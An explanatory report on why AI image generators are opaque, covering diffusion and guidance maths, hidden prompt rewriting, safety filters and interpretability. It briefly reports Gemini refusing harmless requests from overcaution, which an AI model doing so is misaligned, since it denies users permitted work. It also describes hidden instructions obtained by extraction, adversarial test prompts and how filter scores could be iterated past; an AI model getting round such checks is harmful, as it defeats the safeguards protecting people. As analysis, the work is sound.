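# The black box problem in AI image generators: how pictures are decided and what users can learn about it

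## How an image generator works and what it means to call it a black box

An AI image generator is a program that produces a new picture from a written description (the prompt) and sometimes also a photograph. These programs became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion appeared. By September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

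A black box is a system that a person can study only through what goes in and what comes out. Image generators get this label because a prompt never describes a whole picture. The prompt "a doctor", for example, leaves out the doctor's sex, age and skin tone, the setting and the camera angle, all of which a finished picture needs. Each of these is an open detail, meaning a feature of the picture that the prompt did not specify and the system had to settle. If the result is a white man of about fifty in a bright hospital corridor, seen from slightly below, the app gives no reason for any of these details.

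Saying that the system "decided" on a man means here only that an open detail came out one way when it could have come out another. It does not imply that anything weighed the options. The wording in the products themselves encourages people to read more into it. Salvaggio (2023), in *How to Read a Generative AI Image System*, pointed to the buttons marked "dream" in Stable Diffusion's app and "imagine" in Midjourney, and argued that such labels hide what happens behind them. The system is doing arithmetic, most of which is easy enough to describe.

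### From noise to a doctor

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the method could produce high-quality pictures. Their training procedure begins by spoiling good ones. A program takes a training image and mixes noise into it according to one line:

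$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

- $x_0$ is the original image, written as a long list of numbers for the colours of its pixels.
- $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is a list of the same length, filled with random numbers from a bell curve. This is the noise.
- $t$ is the step, counted from 1 up to a last step $T$.
- $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$.
- $\bar{\alpha}_t$ (alpha-bar) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original survives at step $t$. Each step has its own small dose of noise, $\beta$. Subtracting each dose from 1 and multiplying the results together, up to step $t$, gives $\bar{\alpha}_t$.

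Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased the variance of the noise added at each step from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those settings, the multiplier on the original image, $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$, is almost 1 at the first step, about 0.28 halfway through and about 0.006 at the end, when the result looks like pure static.

The model is a neural network, a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the noisy image and the step number and estimates the noise. The training program measures the squared difference between this estimate and the noise actually added, adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this many times over the whole training collection. The error measure doesn't include anything about doctors or faces, so any regularities about them in the weights are there because they made the noise estimates more accurate.

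To make a new picture, the program reverses the process, starting from pure noise. The model estimates the noise in the image, and the program subtracts a small fraction of that estimate, scales the result up very slightly and adds a little fresh random noise, except at the last step. It then runs the model on the result and repeats the process. The 2020 version did this 1,000 times per picture, but later methods need far fewer passes. The program generates its random numbers from a single starting number, the seed. If the prompt and settings stay the same, reusing the seed reproduces the picture down to the doctor's tie, and changing it produces a different doctor.

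The words "a doctor" enter the process through a second network, the text encoder, which turns the prompt into lists of numbers, one list for each token (a word or piece of a word). The denoising network takes in these lists through a mechanism called cross-attention. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described this arrangement, which Stable Diffusion made famous. At several layers, the network computes a set of proportions over the prompt's tokens for each region of the half-finished picture, then adds a blend of the tokens' numbers to that region in those proportions. It does this for every region at every step, so the word "doctor" affects the corridor wall as well as the coat.

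Rombach and colleagues also reduced the computing needed by denoising a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. They first trained a pair of networks, an encoder to compress images and a decoder to restore them. At a compression factor of eight, one of several they tested, an image 512 pixels square becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. After denoising, the decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass.

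The numbers that the networks compute while making a picture are its activations. They include the encoded prompt, the attention proportions and the output of every layer at every step. Activations are specific to one run, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends and are used for every picture the model makes. Everything that turned this particular noise into a man in a corridor passed through the activations.

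*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten technical reports on leading models and found that flow matching had replaced the older noise-guessing target. In flow matching, the model learns the direction of a straight path from noise to image, which the program can follow in a handful of steps. The difference hardly matters here, so this report calls both kinds "diffusion models". Both use a very large learned formula to turn random noise into a picture.

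### Pictures as sequences

An autoregressive image model works more like a chatbot. A tokenizer first learns to represent any image as a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of visual codes. To make a picture, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the picture is complete. *OmniGen-AR* (2026) is a recent example in which text and images both become tokens and pass through one network. Every draw adds randomness, whereas a diffusion model gets much of its randomness at the start. Early draws also constrain later ones, so if the first tokens for the head depict grey hair, the tokens for the face will probably suit an older person. Wu and colleagues also describe a growing group of hybrids, in which an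 autoregressive part produces a plan and a diffusion part renders it.

### Three reasons for not knowing

This outline explains how the doctor came to be drawn, but not why he is a man. A system is opaque to a person who can see its outputs but cannot know the reasons for them. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article, *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical knowledge, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms together with the scale at which they operate. Burrell was writing about systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring, but the division carries over well to image generators. A generated picture leaves much more to explain, because it settles dozens of open details at once, while a credit model typically returns one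 score or verdict.

**Secrecy** is the simplest of the three. Someone who gets the corridor doctor from ChatGPT cannot even find out what kind of model made the picture. OpenAI used to disclose more. In an addendum to the system card for GPT-4o (a system card is a provider's published report on a model's safeguards and test results), OpenAI (2025) stated that the new image generator was autoregressive, unlike the diffusion model DALL·E. Outsiders had to look for hints about the rest. A sample picture in OpenAI's launch post shows a whiteboard with a diagram running from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels, and the newsletter Interconnects AI offered a similar hybrid as one of the field's "best guesses".

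A year later, at a press briefing in April 2026, OpenAI declined to say even what kind of model powers ChatGPT Images 2.0, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) does not identify it either. The card for its successor, *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, has a general paragraph on where training data comes from and nothing on the model's design or size. Wu and colleagues, whose survey draws on more than 400 works, write that the leading closed systems, which outsiders can use only through the provider's app or programming interface, "publish almost nothing about how they are built". The survey offers conjectures instead, labelled as such. This kind of opacity is a choice that companies could reverse at any time.

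**Lack of technical knowledge** would remain. If OpenAI published its code and equations, most people who wanted a picture of a doctor could not make use of them. Teaching reduces this kind of opacity, and the account of denoising above helps a little. But a reader who understands that account knows what the seed does and where the prompt enters, and is no closer to knowing why the doctor in the picture is a man.

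That leaves **the scale and form of learned computation**, which is opaque even to experts. HunyuanImage 3.0, one of the largest image generators with public weights, has 80 billion weights, and reading one per second would take about 2,500 years. The form of the computation is perhaps a greater difficulty than its size. A bank's payroll software can also run to millions of lines, but a person wrote each line for a purpose, and another person can usually work out what it was. An image model's weights instead come from many small corrections made during training, and no single weight represents a detail such as the sex of a doctor. A later section explains how such details are decided.

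The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) renamed Burrell's three kinds of opacity intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. The first two names are useful. "Intrinsic" may be too strong, because it suggests that nobody could ever understand these computations, and whether that is true is an open research question.

### Opaque to whom?

These causes do not weigh equally on everyone who might ask about the doctor, so "is it a black box?" has no single answer.

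The user typically faces all three. If the picture came from a small app, the app's owner may keep its own instructions private, in addition to whatever the model's maker withholds.

The *app developer* is the person or firm that builds a tool, such as one for clinic websites, on top of somebody else's model. The developer knows which words the app adds to the user's request and which settings it sends. If the model is closed, the developer sees little more than the user does after that, because the app just sends a request over the internet and gets an image back. Even a developer who fully understands diffusion can't apply that knowledge without access to the model's internals. When a customer complains that the tool keeps drawing male doctors, the developer can change the request and try again, but can say very little about the cause.

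The company that built the model can inspect the model itself. It has the weights and the training records, and its engineers can repeat the run with the same seed and save every activation. Only the third kind of opacity remains for them, but it is enough to leave "why a man?" without a ready answer. "Black box" and "opaque" are therefore worth keeping apart, because the model is opaque to its builder even though it is not a black box in the strict sense.

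The *outside researcher*'s position depends on what the builder has released. With a closed model, the researcher can study only the outputs, as a user does, but with better statistics. With an open-weight model, whose learned weights anyone can download and inspect, the researcher can watch the same computation that the builder watches. Lo (2022) argues in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning* that insiders have no distinct advantage in understanding a complex model over outsiders with equal access to its training. That seems broadly right for the third kind of opacity, so a company cannot reasonably cite the mystery of its own model as grounds for keeping auditors out. Lo also warns that people in power may use opacity to justify a biased result without exposing the technical operations to scrutiny. But outsiders seldom have equal access to training. Published weights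 rarely come with the full training collection, and few outsiders could pay to retrain a large model without some of its photographs to see whether its pictures of doctors change.

### What publishing the weights does

Rombach and colleagues released their trained models, so models of this type are a fair test of how much openness helps. A researcher might download one, enter "a doctor" with the seed 42, and get the man in the corridor. If she runs it again, she gets the same man. Nothing about the run is secret, since she knows the number of layers and the exact starting noise, and she can save every activation to disk.

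Then she looks for the reason the doctor in the picture is a man. The file of weights contains long tables of decimals, labeled by their location in the calculation, such as the seventh layer's attention. The labels don't show what any number contributes to pictures of doctors. If she changes a single weight slightly, the picture will most likely look the same. The activations are no easier to interpret, so she can't find the reason even though she has a complete record of the calculation that produced the picture.

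She is still much better off than the user of a closed app. She can generate a thousand doctors from a thousand seeds, and a patient user of a closed app could do something similar. Because the weights were released, she can also run a harder test that the other user can't. She can compare the activations for "a doctor" with those for "a woman doctor", change some of them partway through a run, and see whether the pictured doctor changes from a man to a woman. If so, the activations she changed affect the outcome, though she may not be able to say what else they affect.

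Her situation also shows why three terms that are often used interchangeably need separate meanings. *Transparency* is a provider's disclosure of facts about a system, such as its data, rules and tests. Releasing the weights was an act of transparency, and publishing a count of the male and female doctors in the training photographs would be another. *Interpretability* is research that tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent and do, as she is attempting with the activations. An *explanation* answers a particular person's question about a particular picture, such as why this doctor is a man. It is faithful if it names what actually caused the result, rather than something that merely sounds plausible.

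A person can have one of these without having another. The researcher has a great deal of transparency but, so far, no explanation. A user who asks a chatbot the same question may within seconds get an explanation without transparency, such as a fluent sentence about most doctors in the training photographs being men, from a company that has published no such figure. The sentence might be true, but neither the user nor the app developer can check it against the computation that produced the picture.

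## The hidden steps between the user's words and the image model

The words "a doctor" go straight into the image model on a researcher's own computer, but rarely in a commercial app. There, a chat model usually reads the words first and writes a new prompt, safety checks run before and after the image model makes the picture, and the user sees only the final result. Any of these steps can decide a detail the user left open, so the doctor in the corridor may have become a man before the image model received the prompt.

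### One request through ChatGPT

People make about 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so ChatGPT is a sensible example. Suppose a clinic manager opens it and types "a doctor talking to a patient".

The manager's message first reaches a chat model, the same kind of model that answers questions in text. In a guide for developers who build on its image tool, OpenAI explains that the chat model determines when to call the image generator and whether to make a new picture or edit one already in the conversation. The app presumably works similarly, though the guide covers only the developer interface.

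Before the request goes to the image generator, a safety check compares it with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes this check as a set of classifiers, models that sort requests into permitted and forbidden. By Images 2.5, OpenAI was using large language models for this check. If the request fails the check, the manager gets a refusal.

The chat model also rewrites the request, automatically altering or expanding the user's words before the image model receives them. This is called prompt rewriting. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a developer asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter, although the original could also mean that the cat has it. It adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is warm. A comparable rewrite for the clinic manager might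 specify the doctor's sex and add a white coat and glasses.

A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines all text and images before they reach the generator. For Images 2.5, OpenAI says it also analyzes uploaded pictures and prompts together to catch malicious edits. For example, a colleague's photograph and the words "in handcuffs outside a courthouse" are harmless separately but can be harmful when combined.

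The image model starts only at this point. OpenAI keeps the type of model secret. At launch, it described Images 2.0 only as a "generalist model" and "GPT for images", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. The secrecy makes it harder to trace how the doctor's sex was decided, because the autoregressive plan might set it in a hybrid, whereas it would emerge during denoising in a pure diffusion model. The chat model and the image model may not even be clearly separate. In the 2025 addendum on GPT-4o, OpenAI described image generation as sitting "natively, deep in the architecture" of the chat model.

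The safety reasoning model then checks the finished picture, and the app delivers it only if it passes. Otherwise, the manager gets a refusal even though the picture already exists.

A user may learn very little from a refusal. Developers can learn somewhat more. OpenAI's image generation guide describes an error message that may give the stage of the block (input or output) and a broad category such as harassment or violence, but no internal labels or scores. For most apps, OpenAI advises developers to show end users a generic main message. OpenAI's *Why was my ChatGPT prompt blocked?* refers people to the usage policies and the support team. In a post on the company's forum, *OpenAI’s Image Generation Is Becoming Useless*, one user complained that the filters were blocking night scenes and ships with "zero feedback". Neither that user nor an outsider could verify what triggered the filters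 in those pictures.

### When the system changes a request instead of refusing it

Images 2.0 introduced a thinking mode, which adds reasoning and tool use to image generation. The system can search the web, plan the composition, produce up to eight matching pictures and check its own output. The Next Web reported that at launch everyone got the faster instant mode, but only paying subscribers got thinking mode. Users have to select thinking mode, according to Heise's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*.

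OpenAI says thinking mode can "turn a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". This adds decisions between the user's words and the picture. If the clinic manager asks for a poster about this winter's flu vaccine, thinking mode plans the layout for her and may take some of the facts from web pages she has never read.

Thinking mode also handles forbidden requests differently, because OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. The company tested its safeguards with 3,112 prompts designed to break its rules. In thinking mode, the first run produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more. An automated grader judged each picture by the consensus of ten judgements. The last two rows below convert OpenAI's counts into shares of all the pictures.

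| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Picture broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Picture broke the rules, and a safety check caught it | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Picture broke the rules and got past the checks | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Because OpenAI wrote every prompt to cause trouble, these rates don't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. When users try to break the rules, about the same share of forbidden pictures gets through in both modes. But the checks caught a forbidden picture in about one in five attempts in instant mode and about one in seventeen in thinking mode, where far more of the attempts ended in an acceptable picture.

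A user who gets a refusal knows that a rule exists, but someone who asks for a gory battle scene and receives a bloodless one may conclude that the model is bad at drawing blood. OpenAI doesn't mention notifying users of such changes in either system card. If an app displays some of the model's reasoning, the change might appear there. A later section discusses whether displayed reasoning is faithful.

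The card for Images 2.5 doesn't separate the two modes, but it breaks the results down by subject. With Sunburst, the more precise of the two new models, 77.0% of the rule-breaking prompts led to a safe picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% got through. The checks blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content but only 9.2% of those for political content, 90.4% of which led to a safe picture. So users who ask for a forbidden sexual image will usually learn that a rule stopped it, but those who ask for a forbidden political one will usually get a picture of some kind. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the safe pictures came from the system softening the request and how many from prompts too weak to produce a violation.

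Developers using OpenAI's newest image models can adjust a "complexity" setting, which controls how much the model plans before it renders the picture. The default is high, and OpenAI warns that higher complexity can "introduce unwanted changes".

### Unseen instructions about people

Providers have also used hidden steps to change who appears in pictures, which the clinic manager left open. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI applied it "at the system level" and reported that users were then 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

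The announcement didn't explain how the technique worked. A spokesperson told New Scientist that OpenAI modified prompts if they were "underspecified". If a prompt described a generic person, the system would instruct DALL·E 2 to show a person of a particular race and gender. Someone who typed "firefighter" could get a picture of a Black woman even if the image model nearly always produced white men without that instruction.

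In October 2023 OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). A chat model now turned users' requests into descriptions for the image model, following written instructions that users couldn't see. Some of the wording became known through extraction, which means getting a chatbot to repeat instructions its operator gave it before the conversation. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) summarizes a February 2024 account by Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben on an Oxford AI ethics blog. Leben had obtained the instructions in December 2023. They directed the chat model to specify the gender and ancestry of people in its image descriptions and to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". By January 2024, the rule had disappeared from the instructions.

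Extracted text isn't perfect evidence, because a chatbot can garble or invent its own instructions. But a rewritten prompt that a developer posted in January 2024 seems to follow a similar rule. The developer had asked for a picture of a child named Kate cooking with friends. The rewrite described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could be left unspecified.

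Equal probability is an odd way to make images realistic. If a rule lists five ancestries, each accounts for a fifth of the doctors, whether the clinic is in Lagos or Oslo. Popular AI notes that OpenAI acknowledged this kind of limit in March 2025, when it wrote that its demographic choices might not match particular cultural or geographic populations. OpenAI also said then that the system should follow users' explicit preferences.

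After a more public failure, Google paused pictures of people in Gemini, its chatbot, and explained why on February 23, 2024. According to Popular AI's summary, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was inappropriate. A mix of ancestries suits "a doctor" but may be wrong for the court of a particular medieval king. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google called the resulting pictures "embarrassing and wrong".

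"Tuned" could mean two things. Google might have written a hidden instruction, as OpenAI did, or it might have trained the model further, which changes its weights. Engineers can delete an instruction in minutes, while retraining takes longer and may have side effects. Users couldn't have told from the pictures which one Google had done.

### When users know exactly what they want

In December 2023, a team from Microsoft and several universities tested how much hidden rewriting hinders someone who has a definite picture in mind. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues gave each participant one of 15 target pictures from marketing, graphic design and architectural photography. Participants wrote prompts to reproduce the target as closely as possible, with at least ten tries and at most 25 minutes. Everyone who finished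 earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8.

The researchers assigned people at random to one of three set-ups:

- DALL·E 2, which took each prompt as written.
- DALL·E 3 with its default behaviour, in which GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt first.
- DALL·E 3 with a hidden message telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged. Some rewriting still happened, but much less.

Participants didn't know which model they had or that anything might alter their words. After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. (An earlier summary from Microsoft Research gives 1,891 people.)

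For every prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures and compared each with the target using CLIP, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers in such a way that similar pictures get similar lists. Their score was the cosine similarity of the two lists, which reaches 1 when the lists point in the same direction. People using DALL·E 3 with little or no rewriting beat the DALL·E 2 group by 0.0164 on average. With the default rewriting, the lead shrank to 0.0069. The share of the advantage that rewriting removed is

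$$\frac{0.0164 - 0.0069}{0.0164} \approx 58\%$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added extraneous details or subtly changed the meaning.

The 58% is a share of a small gain, since the full advantage of DALL·E 3 was only about 0.19 standard deviations. Copying a picture is also close to the worst case for rewriting, because almost any added detail will be wrong. Someone who types "a doctor" with nothing particular in mind may welcome the additions. According to Popular AI, the study's January 2026 revision describes both benefits and harms from rewriting, depending on the task. The models are also old, and OpenAI scheduled both versions of DALL·E for retirement in May 2026. A current chat model may well follow a user's intention better than GPT-4 did.

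No group in the experiment could read the rewritten prompts, so the results don't separate the harm of rewriting from the harm of hiding it. Hiding it probably did some of the harm, because people learn to prompt by seeing what their own words do. People using DALL·E 3 without the default rewriting learned by trial and error and wrote prompts 24% longer than the DALL·E 2 group's. The researchers estimated that these changes in prompting accounted for nearly half of DALL·E 3's advantage. If a participant in the rewriting group changed "wood" to "oak" and a lamp vanished from the picture, GPT-4 might have dropped the lamp from the prompt, but the participant couldn't check.

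### Who can read the rewritten prompt

OpenAI does let developers see the rewrite. When a program requests a picture through a chat model, the reply includes the new text in a field called `revised_prompt`. If the clinic manager were using a firm's app built this way, the firm could read the field and choose to show it to her.

The prompt sent to the image model helps to locate the source of a detail. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a doctor and gets a man in his fifties. If the prompt includes "a male doctor in his fifties", the chat model added the sex and age. If it includes only "a doctor", those details were added later, most likely through associations that the image model learned in training.

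But the field doesn't show why the chat model wrote "male". OpenAI may have instructed it to vary people's sex, the app's developer may have added an instruction, or the chat model may have picked up the habit from its training text. In that last case, explaining why the image shows a man means explaining the chat model's network instead of the image model's. The field also records only the text that goes into the image model, not any planning that happens inside that model afterwards.

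Developers can skip the chat model and send their prompt directly to the image model. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference page for that route, lists `revised_prompt` as an optional field, so a developer can't count on receiving it. A developer could still compare the two routes by generating a few hundred pictures of doctors with each and checking whether the proportion of men changes.

The situation is less clear for people who use the ChatGPT app. When OpenAI launched Images 2.5, it let users share a picture together with "the prompt that got you there". The announcement doesn't specify whether this is the prompt the user typed or the one that reached the image model. The two differ in the otter example, where only one has the otter wearing the scarf.

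Google now also seems to change prompts without telling the user, at least when a request is risky. *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, describes Google's Nano Banana Pro as using "implicit sanitization", meaning that it modifies prompts to produce safer pictures. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 instead follows what the evaluators call a "block-or-leak" strategy, in which filters either block a request or miss it, and the pictures from missed requests tend to be highly toxic. On the evaluators' benchmark, Nano Banana Pro was safe 52% of the time and Seedream 40%, but a Seedream user is more likely to know when a filter has intervened. Nano Banana Pro is a closed model, so the evaluators presumably inferred the modification from its pictures, and they may not have been able to tell whether the prompt had been rewritten or the model had been trained to draw milder pictures.

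xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, offers developers a choice similar to OpenAI's. Its documentation recommends the chat tool when a picture is one step in a longer conversation. For those who "already have the exact prompt" and want direct control over the picture's shape and resolution, xAI points to separate image endpoints (addresses to which a program sends its requests). The advice suggests that the chat route may not keep a prompt exact.

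### Whether the layers need to be hidden

OpenAI's guide gives only one reason for rewriting prompts, "improved performance". That is a reason to rewrite them, but not to hide the result from the user. The usual arguments for concealment are preventing misuse, protecting trade secrets and keeping things simple, and they apply to some layers much better than to others.

Preventing misuse is a good reason to keep the details of safety filters private. If a filter showed its score for every draft, a person could keep editing a forbidden request until the score fell below the threshold. This probably explains why OpenAI gives developers coarse categories but not the underlying scores. Preventing misuse is a weaker reason to show ordinary users only a generic message. A determined abuser can open a developer account and read the category there, so honest users are the most likely not to see it.

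A company can also reasonably treat its model's design and its chat model's instructions as trade secrets, because competitors might copy them. Leben's extraction suggests, however, that instructions are hard to keep secret for long. The rewritten prompt for a single picture reveals far less, and any competitor with a developer account can already collect thousands of these prompts. Hiding them from people who use the app therefore protects very little.

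Most users would probably accept simplicity as a reason to hide the rewritten prompt. OpenAI's *Creating images with ChatGPT* (2026) says that one to three clear sentences are usually enough, and part of the reason may be that the system writes the rest. Few people making a birthday card want to read a paragraph about its lighting. But an app could keep its main screen simple and put the rewritten prompt behind a link.

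When every step is hidden, users can't tell a rule from a learned habit, and the difference affects what they should do. If the clinic manager keeps getting male doctors because of an instruction, she can complain to the company that wrote it, which can remove it overnight. If the cause is a habit in the image model's weights, nobody wrote it or can simply delete it, so she would do better to type "a woman doctor" whenever she wants one. Repeated testing from outside, the subject of a later section, can measure how often men appear but doesn't identify the layer responsible. The rewritten prompt would at least show her whether the word "male" was there before the image model started, and neither misuse nor trade secrecy is much of a reason to withhold it.

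## Why the builders cannot simply read off the model's choices

Suppose the clinic manager's app does show her the rewritten prompt, and it contains only "a doctor talking to a patient". The prompt doesn't mention the doctor's sex, but the picture shows a male doctor, so the image model must have determined that detail. Its builders can save every number it computed, but none of those numbers is a setting for the doctor's sex.

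### How a detail settles when no rule mentions it

At each denoising step, the network works from the half-finished picture, the encoded prompt and its weights. Early on, the picture is nearly all static, and many different doctors could be underneath. Because training penalises the squared error, the best estimate is an average of the possibilities, with common ones counting for more. The first estimate is therefore a blur of many doctors.

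But static is never perfectly even, so one patch may by chance fit short hair slightly better than long hair. When the program removes a little of the estimated noise, the picture moves slightly closer to pictures of short-haired doctors, and the next estimate shifts further towards them. Short hair makes a man more likely, and a man makes a tie more likely, until eventually only men fit the picture.

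Researchers can show that each ingredient matters by changing it while keeping the others the same. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) did this with the noise. The researchers searched for starting noise that would make a neutral prompt produce a picture of a person of roughly the race and gender they had chosen. The weights stayed the same, and the final prompt mentioned neither attribute.

Learned patterns differ between systems. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) gave the same four neutral prompts to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and the two had opposite gender defaults. Over 60% of OpenAI's pictures showed men when the prompt was "a human being", "a person" or "an individual", but men were a minority when it was "someone". Few people would expect this change in wording to matter. Both systems are closed, so hidden prompt rewriting may explain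 part of the difference.

### Turning up the prompt

Left alone, the prompt often has too weak an effect, and the picture drifts away from the request. Most diffusion systems correct this with classifier-free guidance, which the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) traces to a 2022 paper by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans. At each step, the program runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write it in this form (with the symbols simplified here):

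$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

- $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ is the noise estimate with the empty prompt.
- $\epsilon_{c}$ is the estimate with the user's prompt.
- $w$ is the guidance strength. At 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the program uses the prompted estimate unchanged.
- $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the estimate that the program actually uses.

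Take a single number in the grid. If the network estimates 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, a strength of 7.5 gives

$$0.20 + 7.5 \times (0.24 - 0.20) = 0.50$$

The result is far outside both of the network's estimates. A strength of 7.5 is quite ordinary. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists it as the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

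Exaggeration favours typical pictures. In an idealized account, guidance takes the probability that a picture would carry the caption, raises it to the power $w$ (the guidance strength), and multiplies the result by how common the picture is. If a picture of a man in a white coat is 1.2 times as likely to have the caption "a doctor" as a similar picture of a woman, perhaps because captions more often call the woman a nurse, the man has an advantage of 1.2 at strength 1 and $1.2^{7.5}$, or about 3.9, at strength 7.5.

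Real sampling doesn't follow this ideal exactly. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, worked out what happens during a run when a prompt has several distinct kinds of answer, some more common than others. Early on, guidance pulls every run towards the weighted average of all the answers, which is nearer to the common ones. When the kinds separate, the rare ones are still reachable, and guidance doesn't make them less so, but few runs are still in a position to reach them. Near the end, guidance squeezes together the runs heading for the same kind of answer, so their fine details become more alike.

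The proofs assume that each kind of answer forms a simple bell-shaped cluster, which real photographs of doctors surely don't. Still, the team's tests on full-size diffusion models fit the theory. Strong guidance early in the run reduced variety across pictures, and very strong guidance late in the run made fine details nearly identical. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) also found that standard measures of variety typically fell as guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

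Kim and colleagues measured how guidance strength affects gender by generating portraits for 33 occupations at five strengths. On FLUX.2, the share of women varied by 15.9 percentage points on average across the strengths. They also compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, each in four wordings. Stronger guidance on FLUX.2 increased the share of men in 96.2% of cases for male-majority occupations, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of cases for female-majority ones.

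Guidance exaggerates whatever separates the prompted estimate from the unprompted one, so it doesn't always favour the majority. Kim and colleagues inferred that FLUX.2 leans female when it has no prompt. The dividing line between adding women and adding men was at about 63% women. An occupation that came out 55% female at low guidance was more male than the model's baseline, and stronger guidance tended to add men. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards "male", the line moved to 50% and the asymmetry shrank. That is good evidence for their explanation, because changing the suspected cause changed the effect.

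Settings other than guidance also have such effects. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of sampling procedure and its settings could raise or lower bias without any change to the trained model.

### Why one number seldom means one thing

A unit (or neuron) is a single position in a layer's output. Most units respond to several unrelated things, so an engineer can't count on finding one number in the activations that stands for "man".

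A toy model with two units, A and B, shows why this is a problem. A man in the picture adds 3 to A and 1 to B, while grey hair adds 1 to A and 3 to B. If A is at 3, the picture may contain a man or a great deal of grey hair. An engineer who reads both units can still work out what is in the picture, because only a man with grey hair puts both at 4. Now suppose a hospital corridor adds 2 to each unit. Two readings of 4 could then mean a grey-haired man or a very prominent corridor with nobody in it.

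Researchers call the crowded case superposition, meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that finding units with several meanings doesn't prove superposition. The toy model's units were already mixed when it had only two concepts. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), adds that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to the mixing in a trained model. The cause matters because mixed units are much easier to untangle when the model has at least as many units as concepts.

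Some units do have a single meaning. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), they can sit in the same layer as units with mixed meanings, so finding a single-meaning unit doesn't tell an engineer much about its neighbours. Concepts also spread across many numbers. *Cones* (2023), an early study of image generators, linked each of several particular subjects in a text-to-image diffusion model to a small cluster of weights in the attention layers. The researchers had to change the weights in a cluster together to make its subject appear.

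The builders therefore have no list where they can look up "doctor's sex". They have to work out which combination of numbers corresponds to it, then check that changing the combination changes the picture. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section explains, automate part of the search.

### When the details become fixed

It would help to know when to look for a detail such as the doctor's gender. The same seed, prompt and settings will always produce a man, so in one sense that detail is fixed before the first step. It is more useful to ask when it becomes readable in the activations and how long it can still be changed.

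In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, running it for 50 steps per picture. They recorded the model's activations at the first, middle and last steps and used sparse autoencoders to split them into features. They named each feature by checking which objects appeared in the parts of the finished pictures where it had been active. They then used the features to predict where each object named in 5,000 new prompts would end up in the picture.

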